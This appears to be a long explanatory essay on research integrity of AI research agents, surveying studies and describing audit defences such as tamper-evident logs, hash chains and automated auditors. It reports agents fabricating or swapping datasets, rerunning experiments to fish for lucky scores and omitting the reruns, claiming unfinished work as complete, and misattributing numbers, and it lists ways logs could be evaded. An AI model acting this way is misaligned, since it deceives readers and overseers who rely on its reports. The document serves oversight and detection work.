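No training on the test set was found, but some systems had changed the data. In five of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the supplied dataset or made up a new one. It reported 100% accuracy in three of these runs and 97% in a fourth, well above the highest accuracy possible on the real test set. Agent Laboratory changed the data in two of its 20 runs. In one of them, its log included a note that a synthetic dataset would make training or prototyping faster. Neither of the resulting papers disclosed the change, and The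 AI Scientist v2's papers did not always disclose its changes either.

This differs from hiding a null result. The reader gets a result, but it comes from a different experiment from the one described.

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes SciIntegrity-Bench, which tests this behaviour more directly. It put seven models in situations where the only correct response was to admit that the task could not be done. The models failed in 34.2% of cases. When the data they needed was missing, all seven made up synthetic data, and they differed only in whether they disclosed it. Removing the pressure to finish the task sharply reduced undisclosed fabrication, but the models still fabricated data, so relaxing an agent's instructions may make its report more candid without making the experiment any better.

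### Rerunning until the score improves

Newer agents have also been found to select results themselves, without a separate selector. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing time each on specialised chips. Each model had to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing method. The researchers then compared the gains with those from a recent human paper that neither model had seen.

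Both models struggled and began repeating nearly identical training runs. Results vary by chance from run to run, so enough repetitions will make even a useless technique look like an improvement. The transcripts showed that both models recognised this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of the model in training). In its write-up, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures, while Sol did not mention its reruns at all.

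Once the researchers discounted the reruns, Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 15% of the human paper's gains, adjusted for how much it slowed training. Owen and Bye are unsure whether the models were cheating deliberately, confused or behaving incoherently, and the test covers only one research problem. But of the agent behaviour described here, this comes closest to Rosenthal's file drawer, because the agents ran the experiments and then left out the unlucky ones.

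### Papers that describe work nobody did

Some agents also report experiments they never ran. Ding and colleagues cite an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none had been verified. The prompt was the only safeguard against false claims, and the gap between claimed and verified successes did not close until verification was built into the system itself.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) presents the largest test of this kind, a benchmark of 15 problems from fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, supplied the problems by proposing unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. For each problem, a scientist stated what a good follow-up would have to establish. An AI model drafted detailed grading criteria from the scientists' answers,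 and the scientists corrected the drafts.

Nine agents each wrote one paper on each of 15 problems, for a total of 135 papers. The agents had no time limit, and the researchers could restart an agent up to five times if it stopped early. Each agent had to submit its code and logs with each paper. The instructions also set out rules of conduct, including that every number in a paper must trace to a log entry.

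OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then judged each submission four times. No paper met all the scientists' requirements, and 114 of the 135 failed the integrity check, a test of whether the paper can be trusted at all.

| Model | Papers passing the integrity check (of 15) | Integrity criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% |
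| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0 | 54.4% |

A paper failed if it broke any one of about 18 criteria. Lee and colleagues call the failing papers "not honest", which is harsh for a paper with one mistake. But the strict standard does not explain most of the failures. When they required only 90% of the criteria, GPT-6 Astra passed on 13 papers and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on nine each, while the other six models still had no passes.

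The most common fault was a mismatch between the paper and its code, which the judge found in 90 papers. In 85, the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have completed work it had not done. Many papers had several of these faults. Cruder cheating was rare. Only two papers contained results the agent had typed directly into the code and presented as computed.

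An agent can make a false claim because it checked its work carelessly. In one project, Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch program included them at only one. The agent then wrote a second program to confirm that every experiment had finished, but this program compared the runs with the launch program's list instead of the original plan. Fable 5 reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs had never started, and it kept relying on this check in later reviews. Lee and colleagues found overly lenient self-checking in 58 of the 64 projects whose records they read.

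### Whether the judge can be trusted

GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the best-scoring model, which is a reason to suspect bias, because language models sometimes favour their own writing. GPT-6 Astra's developer also built the runner-up.

*Beyond fabrication*, a follow-up study by Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), tested for self-preference by having Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. Claude Opus 5.5 was more lenient, passing 12 papers where GPT-6 Astra had passed six, and the two judges disagreed on eight. But it also rated the papers by OpenAI's models as the cleanest, followed by those of Anthropic's models and then those of the three open-weight models (DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM). Self-preference is therefore unlikely to explain all of OpenAI's lead. Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's models, although with so few papers the difference could be due to chance.

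Alfaqeeh and colleagues also built a checker that uses no language model. It searches the agent's result files for each number in a paper, and certifies the number if the words around it in the file match those around it in the paper. People who checked 85 certified numbers agreed that 78 of them had the right source. Across 99 papers, the checker certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% of the numbers from each of the other models.

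That gap probably exaggerates the difference in accuracy. In the hand-labelled samples, the checker recognised only a third to two fifths of the numbers that had a proper source. It could not have certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers unless it worked better on that model's files, perhaps because they were tidier. The checker also completed only four of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers. The ranking of the leading models has some independent support, but the exact pass counts depend heavily on the judge.

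### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also went through the original judgments criterion by criterion. The agents' papers failed 52% of the checks on whether the paper matched the code, and 38% of those on whether its numbers could be traced. Typical examples were a paper that claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another that claimed ten repetitions with different random seeds when the agent had run nine.

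Criteria on selective reporting, the fault closest to the human file drawer, failed only 5% of the time. The true rate is probably higher, because the judge could only notice an omitted experiment if it had left a record. Required files or records were missing or inadequate in 128 of the 135 submissions, and these could include a list of attempted work. About half the research problems were also exploratory, with no single score to maximise, so the agents had less reason to pick a winning run.

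To find out where the unsupported numbers came from, the researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. They set aside 45 that were not results, such as settings. Of the remaining 211, 158 had the right source and 53 did not. For 47 of those 53, the same value appeared in the agent's files but belonged to something else. The other six did not appear in the files, but that doesn't prove the agent invented them. Some came from earlier literature, and others may have been calculated during writing and never saved.

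After an adjustment for how the researchers had drawn the sample, 81% of the unsupported numbers were in the files under another heading. These are some of the cases:

| What the agent reported | What the value was in its files |
|---|---|
| The accuracy of a simulation using the proposed method | The accuracy of the baseline method |
| An error rate | A standard deviation from a different experiment |
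| An average over three runs | The result of a single run |
| The extra operations a quantum circuit needed, 1.57 times the original | A timing record of 1.57 seconds |

Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that agents mostly misplace real results and seldom invent them. Their own data give a reason to doubt this, because the agents' files contain so many numbers that a wrong value often matches one of them by accident. When the researchers slightly altered reported values to make them wrong, 88% of the altered values still appeared somewhere in the files. A plausible number that an agent made up would therefore usually have looked like a misplaced real result.

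Some of the 47 are still convincing. An agent might plausibly attach a baseline's accuracy to the wrong method. The timing record is more likely to be a coincidence, in which case nobody knows where the agent got 1.57. The share of numbers that agents invent could therefore be well above the one in five that the study's figures imply.

The cause matters to developers because they could prevent misplaced numbers by having a program insert results into the paper directly from the files. Either way, readers see a result that the described experiment did not produce, so the cause matters less to them.

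### Agents that gave up the better story

The two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* are the main evidence against the claim that agents report selectively. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model usage for each. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. The agents dropped marketable claims in favour of negative results, and a review of their logs found no hidden experiments.

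In one study, the agent tested whether adjusting a language model's internal weights could control its personality traits. It planned to claim that training one trait also changed behaviour the agent had not trained, but dropped the claim when an early test found no such effect. Later it compared its method with a rival that had the same training budget, and it also reported that result, which overturned the paper's new main claim.

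The other question was how to detect when a model that predicts from tables of data has become unreliable. The agent's early ideas failed, and it decided to write a paper about the failure. When repeating the experiment on a second model seemed to contradict this conclusion, the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. This was careful work, but it also protected a conclusion the agent had already reached.

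Before seeing any results, the researchers surveyed twelve collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation and policy. The respondents knew how the agents would work but not which questions they would receive. One item listed six possible events, and respondents could select any number that they expected to appear in the record of at least one of the papers.

| Event | Respondents who expected it (of 11) |
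|---|---|
| The agent gets stuck in a loop of errors it cannot resolve | 9 |
| It p-hacks or reports results selectively | 7 |
| The paper has obvious formatting faults | 7 |
| It fabricates or hallucinates results | 6 |
| It misreports or lies about an experiment | 4 |
| It takes a catastrophic action | 2 |

One person did not answer this part, so the total is 11. Almost all the respondents had co-authored the study, and they had little confidence in their predictions. The 7 of 11 are therefore a small group of informed people who expected cherry-picking and did not see it. That makes the result more surprising, but it doesn't mean the result applies more widely.

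Both original authors rejected the papers. One praised the paper's honest reporting and well-documented limitations, but objected that a few failed attempts could not show that a detector was impossible. The other thought the results came from choices made after the fact. The agents had reported what they did, but their negative results were weak.

Claude Opus 4.8 also took part in *Into the Unknown*, where all 15 of its papers failed the integrity check. The case-study researchers looked for experiments that the agent had hidden or misrepresented to make its conclusion more compelling, whereas *Into the Unknown*'s judge looked for any mismatch between the paper and the work. A harmless error in the number of training rounds could therefore fail a paper in *Into the Unknown* without counting as misconduct in the case studies. The case-study agent also had more help. It had instructions to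 double-check its subagents, and these checks caught results the subagents had invented. It also went through many rounds of criticism from AI reviewers.

GPT-5.6 Sol's record is also mixed, so a model that reports honestly on one task may not do so on another. When the case-study researchers repeated one project with it, the model recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. In Epoch AI's test, it reran its experiments to get lucky scores and left the reruns out of its report. This may be because Epoch AI asked for a higher score, while the case-study researchers asked a question and accepted a negative answer. The setups differed in too many other ways to establish the reason.

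### Omission and false report

The reruns that GPT-5.6 Sol left out were real results, like the unpublished studies in Rosenthal's file drawer. A paper that claims ten repetitions when the agent ran nine, or reports the baseline's accuracy as the new method's, has a different fault, because it states something that did not happen.

Publishing the missing studies can correct an omission but not a false statement. In the earlier example of the memory exercise, adding the 83 missing studies would bring the average back to its true value, because all 100 results were real. If several of the 17 published studies had reported numbers from another experiment, the average would probably still be wrong with all 100 studies in print, and readers couldn't tell from the papers which ones to remove.

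Scientists make false reports as well. Alfaqeeh and colleagues point to statcheck, a program that recalculates published statistics, which found at least one inconsistency in about half of the psychology papers it examined. *Into the Unknown* has no human comparison. Its judge needs an author's complete working files, and nobody knows how many human papers would pass. The evidence shows that false reports are common in agents' papers, at least on hard problems, and may be more common than omissions, but it doesn't show that agents misreport their work more often than people do.

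Most remedies for the file-drawer problem assume that each report is true. A journal for null results could publish an agent's account of a failed experiment that the agent never ran. The fail-safe N calculation assumes that the published results are genuine. If an agent publicly registered a plan for ten repetitions, ran nine and reported ten, its paper would still match the registered plan.

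## What a complete run log can and cannot show

If an agent runs nine repetitions but reports ten, its run log will contain nine entries, and anyone who compares the log with the paper can see the discrepancy. Readers could find the bird agent's nineteen unreported runs the same way, but how far they can trust the log depends on who wrote it.

Scientists keep laboratory notebooks partly to have a full record of their experiments, but they write the notebooks themselves and may be embarrassed by the results. After a disappointing experiment, a researcher can leave the page blank or blame a faulty instrument. Software for tracking machine-learning experiments doesn't remove the problem. Keita and Homan (2026) point out in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* that researchers decide what such software records and which runs to share, and can edit the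 records before sharing them.

A harness can record an agent's work without the agent's help. In *K-Dense BYOK*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) describe a research assistant, made by their own company, that keeps two records. The agent writes a notebook of its hypotheses, observations and decisions. The application separately logs each of the agent's actions and gives the agent no tool for writing to this log, because "a record the agent could author would not be evidence about the agent".

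The log is not perfectly separated from the agent. It is a plain text file in the project folder, and the agent runs commands with the researcher's permissions, so the agent could presumably edit it. An operator who wants a log that outsiders can trust should store it where the agent can't reach it.

### What the log should contain

In the bird example, a reader who suspects selective reporting would want to find these things in the log:

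| Entry | What a reader could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The plan, with the time the agent wrote it | Whether blurring was the original hypothesis or one of twenty ideas |
| The version of the code behind each run | Whether the paper describes the program that actually ran |
| The data that each run read | Whether the agent used the test photographs during development |
| Every run and its output, including crashes | What happened to the nineteen changes that did not win |
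| Deleted and overwritten files | Whether some results existed and then disappeared |
| A link from each number in the paper to an output file | Whether the 82% came from the run with blurred photographs |

The idea of logging automated research is older than language models. Ding and colleagues mention the Robot Scientist programme, whose machines ran yeast experiments two decades ago and logged their hypotheses and the origin of each result in machine-readable form.

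In Brueckner and colleagues' system, each line of the log records the tool the agent used, its inputs, the time, the model, and the files it read and wrote. The application also stores a hash of each file, a short code calculated from its contents. Changing one character changes the hash, so two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical. If the agent cites a graph in its notebook and later redraws it, the application marks the citation as out of date.

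Logging what a command did is harder, because a single command can start a program that changes many files. The application compares the project folder before and after each command and labels the resulting links "observed". If two commands finish too close together for it to separate their effects, it labels the links "inferred". A link that only the agent has reported stays "declared".

Brueckner and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their log. It does not record random seeds or software library versions, so a reader may know which program ran and still be unable to run it again. When one subagent hands work to another, the log misses the second one's work. It also leaves out jobs on rented computers, although the application keeps separate records of those jobs and their cost. If the bird agent trained its programs on rented computers, its most important runs would be missing from the main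 log.

### How a hash chain reveals changes

An append-only log accepts new entries but does not let anyone change or remove old ones. A hash chain makes violations visible by storing in each entry the hash of the previous one.

Suppose the bird log has one entry per run, and someone later changes the accuracy in entry 7 from 74% to 79%. The hash of entry 7 no longer matches the copy stored in entry 8. The forger can correct that copy, but this changes entry 8, so its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 9, and so on to the end of the log. Deleting or reordering entries creates the same kind of mismatch.

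The log's owner can recalculate the whole chain in a fraction of a second. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes more generally that an append-only log under the operator's control can provide evidence of tampering, but readers still have to trust the operator. The chain becomes useful to outsiders when someone other than the owner holds a copy of its latest hash. A laboratory can share that hash without revealing any results, because nobody can work out the log's contents from it.

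*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a recorder that does this automatically. It groups an agent's actions into batches, calculates one hash covering each batch and all earlier batches, and publishes that hash on a public blockchain, where the operator can't change it. With batches of 100, this cost $2.30 for 100,000 actions. The recorder added about 48 microseconds to each action, and in tests on mostly artificial workloads it detected every edit, deletion and reordering without a false alarm.

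A journal or a timestamping service could hold the hashes instead of a blockchain, provided that everyone concerned trusts it. The techniques are well tested. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces them to early work on digital timestamps and to Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites. An auditor can check one entry without the whole log. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design in which the proof for a log of 80 million entries takes up about three kilobytes.

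A hash chain can reveal tampering only with entries that reached the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that they did not try to guarantee that every action reaches the recorder, so an intact chain does not rule out a file drawer of unlogged runs. Someone who controls the computer can also write false new entries, which the chain will preserve just as it does true ones.

### Counting runs from outside

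Keita and Homan try to close this gap with K-Veritas, a program that researchers place in front of the command that starts an experiment. The program records the output, the code and the computer's activity, and sends a hash of the record to an outside service. The service signs the hash with a key the researchers never hold. It also registers every run when it ends, including runs that failed or that the researcher interrupted, so the signed record includes how many runs there were and how many the researcher kept.

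K-Veritas logs each agent action before letting it take effect. This is stronger than telling an agent to keep a log, because the agent can't act first and skip the entry.

Even so, a single logged command can run several experiments. One published K-Veritas record covers a training run of 2 hours and 23 minutes and lists one run, which was kept, and no failed or interrupted runs. A script that trained twenty models in turn and printed only the best score would presumably also count as one run. A reader could find the training loop in the stored code, but would have to look for it.

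Computing bills provide a separate check on the log, because the company that rents out the machines has no stake in the result and the agent can't change the bill by editing its own files. If one run takes 15 minutes and the bill is for five hours, the agent had time for about twenty runs, and a paper that describes only one should explain the rest. The estimate is rough, since some of the time may have gone to crashes and debugging.

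Bills are less informative about experiments that cost little to run. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) report in *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* that their system used 74 subagent sessions and 1,625 calls to a language model to produce a four-page paper. The model's provider could count those calls. The final experiments, however, took 79 seconds on an ordinary Apple computer and generated no bill, so the agent could have run them a hundred times without leaving a trace outside the machine.

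### An auditor with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues measured how much logs and code help an auditor find four kinds of fault: training on test data, choosing easy datasets, choosing a flattering measure of success, and choosing which result to report after seeing the test scores, which they call post-hoc selection. For each fault, they assembled 200 research projects by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, half of them with the fault. Where the systems had produced too few examples, the researchers planted the fault in a finished project and altered the logs to match.

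The auditor was a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It received rules for recognising one particular fault and answered yes or no for each project. The researchers compared its answers when it saw only the paper with those it gave when it also saw the logs and code.

| Fault | Detected, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Detected, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
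|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy datasets | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Training on test data | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Choosing a flattering measure | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |

The auditor was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with logs and code. Post-hoc selection, the fault closest to the file-drawer problem, remained the hardest to detect. The detection rate doubled, but false alarms did not fall.

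The auditor had an easier task than a journal would, because it knew which fault to look for. The logs were also sure to contain evidence of the planted faults, because the researchers had put it there. But the auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast, inexpensive model from 2025, and current models would probably do better. The auditor received the logs and the code together, so the comparison cannot show how much each helped.

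False alarms can persist even with a newer model. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) adapted Luo and colleagues' method to look for mismatches between papers and code in 96 projects by a single agent system. Using GPT-5.4, the adapted auditor found all 28 projects that had a mismatch, but its overall accuracy was only 31%, which means it flagged 94 of the 96. The method was not designed for this task, and Shen and colleagues were comparing it with their own tool, ReAgent, which first lists a paper's claims and then looks for the code behind each one. ReAgent found 23 of the 28 mismatched projects and, by the same arithmetic, wrongly flagged 16 of the 68 sound ones.

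### What a flag is worth

Half of the projects in Luo and colleagues' experiment had the fault. If the fault is rarer than that among the papers a journal receives, most of the auditor's accusations will be wrong.

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers by agents, and 100 of them report a result chosen after the fact. With logs and code, the auditor detects 67 of these, but it also flags 243 (27%) of the other 900. Only 67 of the 310 flagged papers, or about 22%, have the fault. For half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 7%.

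The audit is still informative. Without the logs, only about 12% of flagged papers would have the fault, hardly more than the 10% among papers picked at random. With the logs, a paper that the auditor clears has about a 5% chance of having the fault, half the original 10%. A journal could use the audit to decide which papers a person should examine, but it should not reject papers based on the audit alone.

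The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common the fault is. If half the papers had it, as might happen with agents whose selectors have access to the test scores, 71% of the flags would be correct.

Putting the same rates into the audit inequality, q(d − f)P > g, gives the penalty P that would deter an agent from omitting bad results. With logs and code, the detection rate d is 0.67 and the false alarm rate f is 0.27, a gap of 0.40. With the paper alone, the rates are 0.32 and 0.25, a gap of 0.07. The table gives the penalty needed to outweigh a gain of 2 points.

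| Share of reports audited | Penalty must exceed, paper alone | Penalty must exceed, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29 points | 5 points |
| 10% | 286 points | 50 points |

Logs and code therefore reduce the necessary penalty to about a sixth of what it would be without them. They also reduce the harm to honest agents, who at these minimum penalties lose an average of about 1.4 points per report to false accusations with the logs and 7 points without them. A perfect paper earns 10 points. Auditing more reports allows a smaller penalty but applies it to more agents, so only a more accurate auditor reduces the average loss.

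A developer training an agent already has all the logs and can audit every report, so logs may be more useful in training than at a journal. However, the detection rate might fall during training, because Luo and colleagues' systems were not trained against the auditor.

### Tracing a number to its source

Some tools check a paper one claim at a time. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) turns the record of an agent's session into a graph that links each claim to the actions, files and checks that support it. A reviewer can then trace a sentence in the report back to its support without reading the whole session.

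*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent built at Google with this kind of tracing. As it drafts, the agent tags each sentence that contains a number with a pointer to a line in the experiment log. A program then compares the number in the sentence with the one in the log. It checked 639 numbers in 15 papers, and 627 matched. Most of the 12 failures were the program's mistakes, such as treating a processor's memory size as an experimental result.

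The comparison is loose because the program accepts differences of up to 5%. If the bird paper reported 82% and the log contained 80%, the program would accept the 82%, even though that two-point difference is the paper's entire discovery.

Meng and colleagues also audited 75 papers by five systems, including their own, by rerunning each submitted program and comparing its score with the one in the paper. The AI Scientist v2 failed on 7 of the 12 papers they could check this way. In four of the seven, the model that wrote the paper had received results from every stage of the project and reported a score from the wrong stage. In one case the submitted program scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, which they traced to a variant the agent had tested in a side experiment. Meng and colleagues describe these cases as cherry-picking, although in at least one the paper reported a lower score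 than the program's actual score.

Rerunning the code does not catch every inaccurate report. Of Shen and colleagues' 96 projects, 33 reproduced the numbers in their reports, but eight of these had code that did not match the description. One report, for example, credited an improvement to a technique that the code did not use. Comparing the code with the text caught seven of the eight.

Tracing has a more basic weakness as a remedy for selective reporting. It starts from the claims in the paper, so it misses any null result that the agent left out. A reader could trace every number in the bird paper to the correct line of the log even if the paper never mentioned nineteen runs.

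Chen and colleagues' project shows how this can happen without dishonesty. Their agent completed a study on artificial data. A person then asked for something more significant, and the agent did a second study using real sea temperatures. A program later confirmed all 77 numerical claims in the paper against the second study's result files. The paper mentions that the first study took place, and its results section reports a failed forecasting hypothesis from the second. But the score would still have been 77 out of 77 if the paper had omitted both.

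To find omissions, an auditor has to start from the log and check whether the paper reports each run. An ordinary program can list the runs and could add the list to the paper as an appendix. Deciding which runs count as separate experiments is harder, because a log also contains crashes, quick tests and accidental repeats.

### What remains hidden

The most obvious way to defeat a log is to run experiments outside it. An agent with access to a second computer could run experiments there and report only the best result, and Keita and Homan acknowledge that their system would not record those runs. An operator can reduce this risk by giving the agent no other place to run code, but readers have to trust that the operator did so.

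An operator can also discard whole sessions. Suppose the laboratory starts the bird agent ten times, keeps the session with the best result and deposits only that session's log. The log is complete and its hash chain is intact, but the laboratory has withheld the other nine logs. To prevent this, an outside service has to register each session when it begins, before anyone knows the result. K-Veritas opens each agent session with a signature from its server, but a reader would also need a list of all the sessions the laboratory opened for the project.

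Even an honest and complete log may be too long for anyone to read. Producing Chen and colleagues' four-page paper used 203 million tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. Most of these were the same text sent to the model repeatedly, but if only 3% were new, that would still be about six million tokens, or several thousand pages. In practice a program will have to read the log, and its mistakes will then matter in the way the journal example illustrates.

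Companies may refuse to publish logs that contain private data or trade secrets. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content of each action with a separate key, so an operator can show an auditor three entries out of a thousand without revealing the content of the rest. The number, time and tool name of every entry stay readable, so the auditor can see that the other 997 exist. The auditor should choose which entries to open, since an operator could pick three flattering ones.

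Keita and Homan suggest letting companies disclose less. At the lowest level of disclosure they propose, a company would provide only final scores, times, software versions and random seeds. This list omits the number of runs, which a reader worried about selective reporting needs most. A company could add that number without revealing anything about its methods.

A log of actions also leaves out the reasons for them. If the bird agent dropped a run that scored 74%, the log would show that the run existed and that the paper left it out, but not whether the agent dropped it because of the low score or because it had found a bug in the code. Epoch AI could tell why Fable 5 was repeating its training runs because the model wrote that it was fishing for better results.

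Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their log because, they argue, its form varies between models, it raises privacy concerns, and developers may forbid others to record it. Even when the reasoning can be recorded, it may be unreliable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. An auditor may therefore have to judge omissions by their pattern. If an agent drops 12 runs for supposed bugs and all 12 had low scores, the explanation is hard to believe.

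### When a duty to deposit would work

Sharing data and code does little to solve the file-drawer problem in human science, because it lets others check the published analysis but doesn't reveal unpublished studies. An agent's log can include its unpublished studies, so requiring authors to deposit the log does more to counter selective reporting than the same rule could for human researchers. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code with every paper produced by an agent.

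Sharing run logs would have to be compulsory. Keita and Homan cite a study of nearly 750 machine-learning papers from leading security conferences, which found that only 40% came with supporting code or data and that less than half of that material worked. Committees set up to check the material made no significant difference to how much authors shared or whether it ran.

Readers could also draw stronger conclusions when an operator refuses to share a log. In Dye's model, staying silent protects people only while others doubt that they have any evidence, and once harnesses keep logs by default, an operator can no longer plausibly claim to have none. Operators could still use confidentiality as an excuse, so it matters that they can disclose the number of runs without disclosing their contents.

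Deposited files also have to be usable by someone else. Shen and colleagues considered 188 agent projects and had to exclude 79 because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. In another project, the file that should have held a trained model was a web page. Brueckner and colleagues exported 20 sets of results from Claude Science, a research application by Anthropic, and found no record of the software environment in any of them, although Anthropic's documentation describes such a record inside the application. A reader who receives only the exported files cannot use a log that stays inside the application.

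A deposit rule would therefore be most effective if the harness wrote the log, an outside service registered every session at its start and held the hashes, and the deposit listed every run that a program had generated. Journals would also need people to examine the papers that an automated auditor flagged. Most of the technology exists, but Keita and Homan expect it to take three to eight years before conferences could require even signed records of results. Until then, operators will decide which logs to share.

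## How the number of experiments changes the statistics

Readers can use a run log to find out how many experiments an agent ran to get a published result, which has rarely been possible in human science. An improvement that would be convincing if the agent had tried one change may mean nothing if it tried a thousand. Some of the methods scientists use to assess the file-drawer problem work only when the number of hidden experiments is small, while others work for any number as long as somebody knows it.

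### How many experiments agents run

Autoresearch, a short program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, lets an agent edit the training code of a small language model, train the model for about five minutes and keep the edit if the model improves. VentureBeat reported that the agent ran 126 experiments in one night. Over two days it tried about 700 changes, and roughly 20 of them improved the model and also worked on larger models. SkyPilot, which makes software for managing cloud computers, gave an agent the same task and 16 processors, and the agent submitted about 910 experiments in eight hours.

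Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a two-week attempt to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models made about 10,000 runs and reached 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human attempt.

Agents can run many experiments even when each one takes a lot of computation. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes a system at Meta that tries to improve a large model for ranking search suggestions. A typical experiment took three and a half hours on 64 processors, but the system ran about seven experiments at a time and completed 1,097 in 31 days. The system in *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026) was slower, running two to four experiments a day on each project.

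The same result can also take very different numbers of experiments to reach. In Gao, Fang and Zitnik's *AutoScientists* (2026), a team of agents needed 34 experiments to reach a model quality that autoresearch's single agent reached in 65. When the single agent started from a model the team had already improved, it ran 100 experiments and found nothing it could accept.

### What luck alone produces

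Suppose an agent tests n changes, none of which has any effect, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. The table also shows how good the best of the n results will look on average, first in standard deviations and then in points on a benchmark whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

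| Useless changes tested | Chance of at least one false positive | Best result, in standard deviations | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 | 0 points |
| 20 | 64% | 1.9 | 0.9 points |
| 100 | 99.4% | 2.5 | 1.3 points |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 3.2 | 1.6 points |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 3.9 | 1.9 points |

An agent that tries 1,000 useless changes and reports the best will therefore seem to have gained 1.6 points. The false gain grows slowly with the number of changes, and going from 20 to 1,000 less than doubles it. The amount of noise matters more. Half a point of noise is modest compared with some fields. *SERA* (2026), for example, advises scepticism about improvements below 2–3% in tests of coding agents that use only three random seeds.

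In the bird example, suppose each useless change alters the program's success on 100 of the 1,000 test photographs, with gains and losses equally likely. The score will then vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 photographs, or one percentage point. If the selector ranks twenty such changes by test score, the best will on average look about 1.9 points better than the original program, nearly all of the two-point gain in the paper.

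*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured the inflation from keeping only the best score among models trained with different random seeds. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, taking the best of 10 seeds added 0.016 on average, and the best of 100 added 0.026. That is about 1.6 times as much, the same ratio that the theory for pure noise predicts. The median dataset had about 1,900 examples, and the inflation was smaller on larger datasets.

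Agents can find false positives without running new experiments. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for one compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result 54% to 98% of the time. An honest analyst would need to run 15 to 76 independent tests to find a false positive that often.

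### Real gains among the lucky ones

Some of the changes an agent tries usually work, so its best result is partly real and partly luck. Meta's system accepted a change if it improved a measure of error by at least 0.0005 over a control run, which retrained the model without the change. Li and colleagues had set this threshold at the average difference across earlier control runs. If that average ignores the direction of the differences and the noise follows a bell curve, about 21% of useless changes would pass by luck. If all 1,097 changes had been useless, about 230 would have passed, compared with the 325 the system accepted.

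The number of accepted changes is therefore weak evidence of how many helped, and Li and colleagues treat the acceptances as decisions about where to search next. Some of the gains were probably real, because the largest was 0.0041, about twice the gain expected from the best of 1,097 useless changes. Meta also tested the final model on real users, whose searches rose by 0.23% ± 0.15%. Selection among the 1,097 candidates could not have inflated that figure, because it came from a separate test of one model.

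Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, counted the false acceptances directly. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that predicts the type of forest on a plot of land. The simplest selection rule adopted the best change if it raised the program's score on a fixed set of 2,000 examples. Over 30 repetitions, 75 of the changes it adopted, nearly 20% of the total, brought no improvement on a separate set of 50,000 examples.

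The final programs were still about 7.0 points better than the original, and scores on the reused examples overstated that gain by only 0.4 points. That error would matter little to an engineer who just wanted a better program, but if a scientist had reported each adopted change as a finding, one in five of those findings would have been wrong.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) found even less harm. The agents worked on eight datasets for up to several hundred rounds, and their scores on the data used for feedback stayed close to their scores on untouched data. This is compatible with the table above, because most of the feedback sets had 5,000 to 50,000 examples, which keeps the noise small, and the agents made large real gains.

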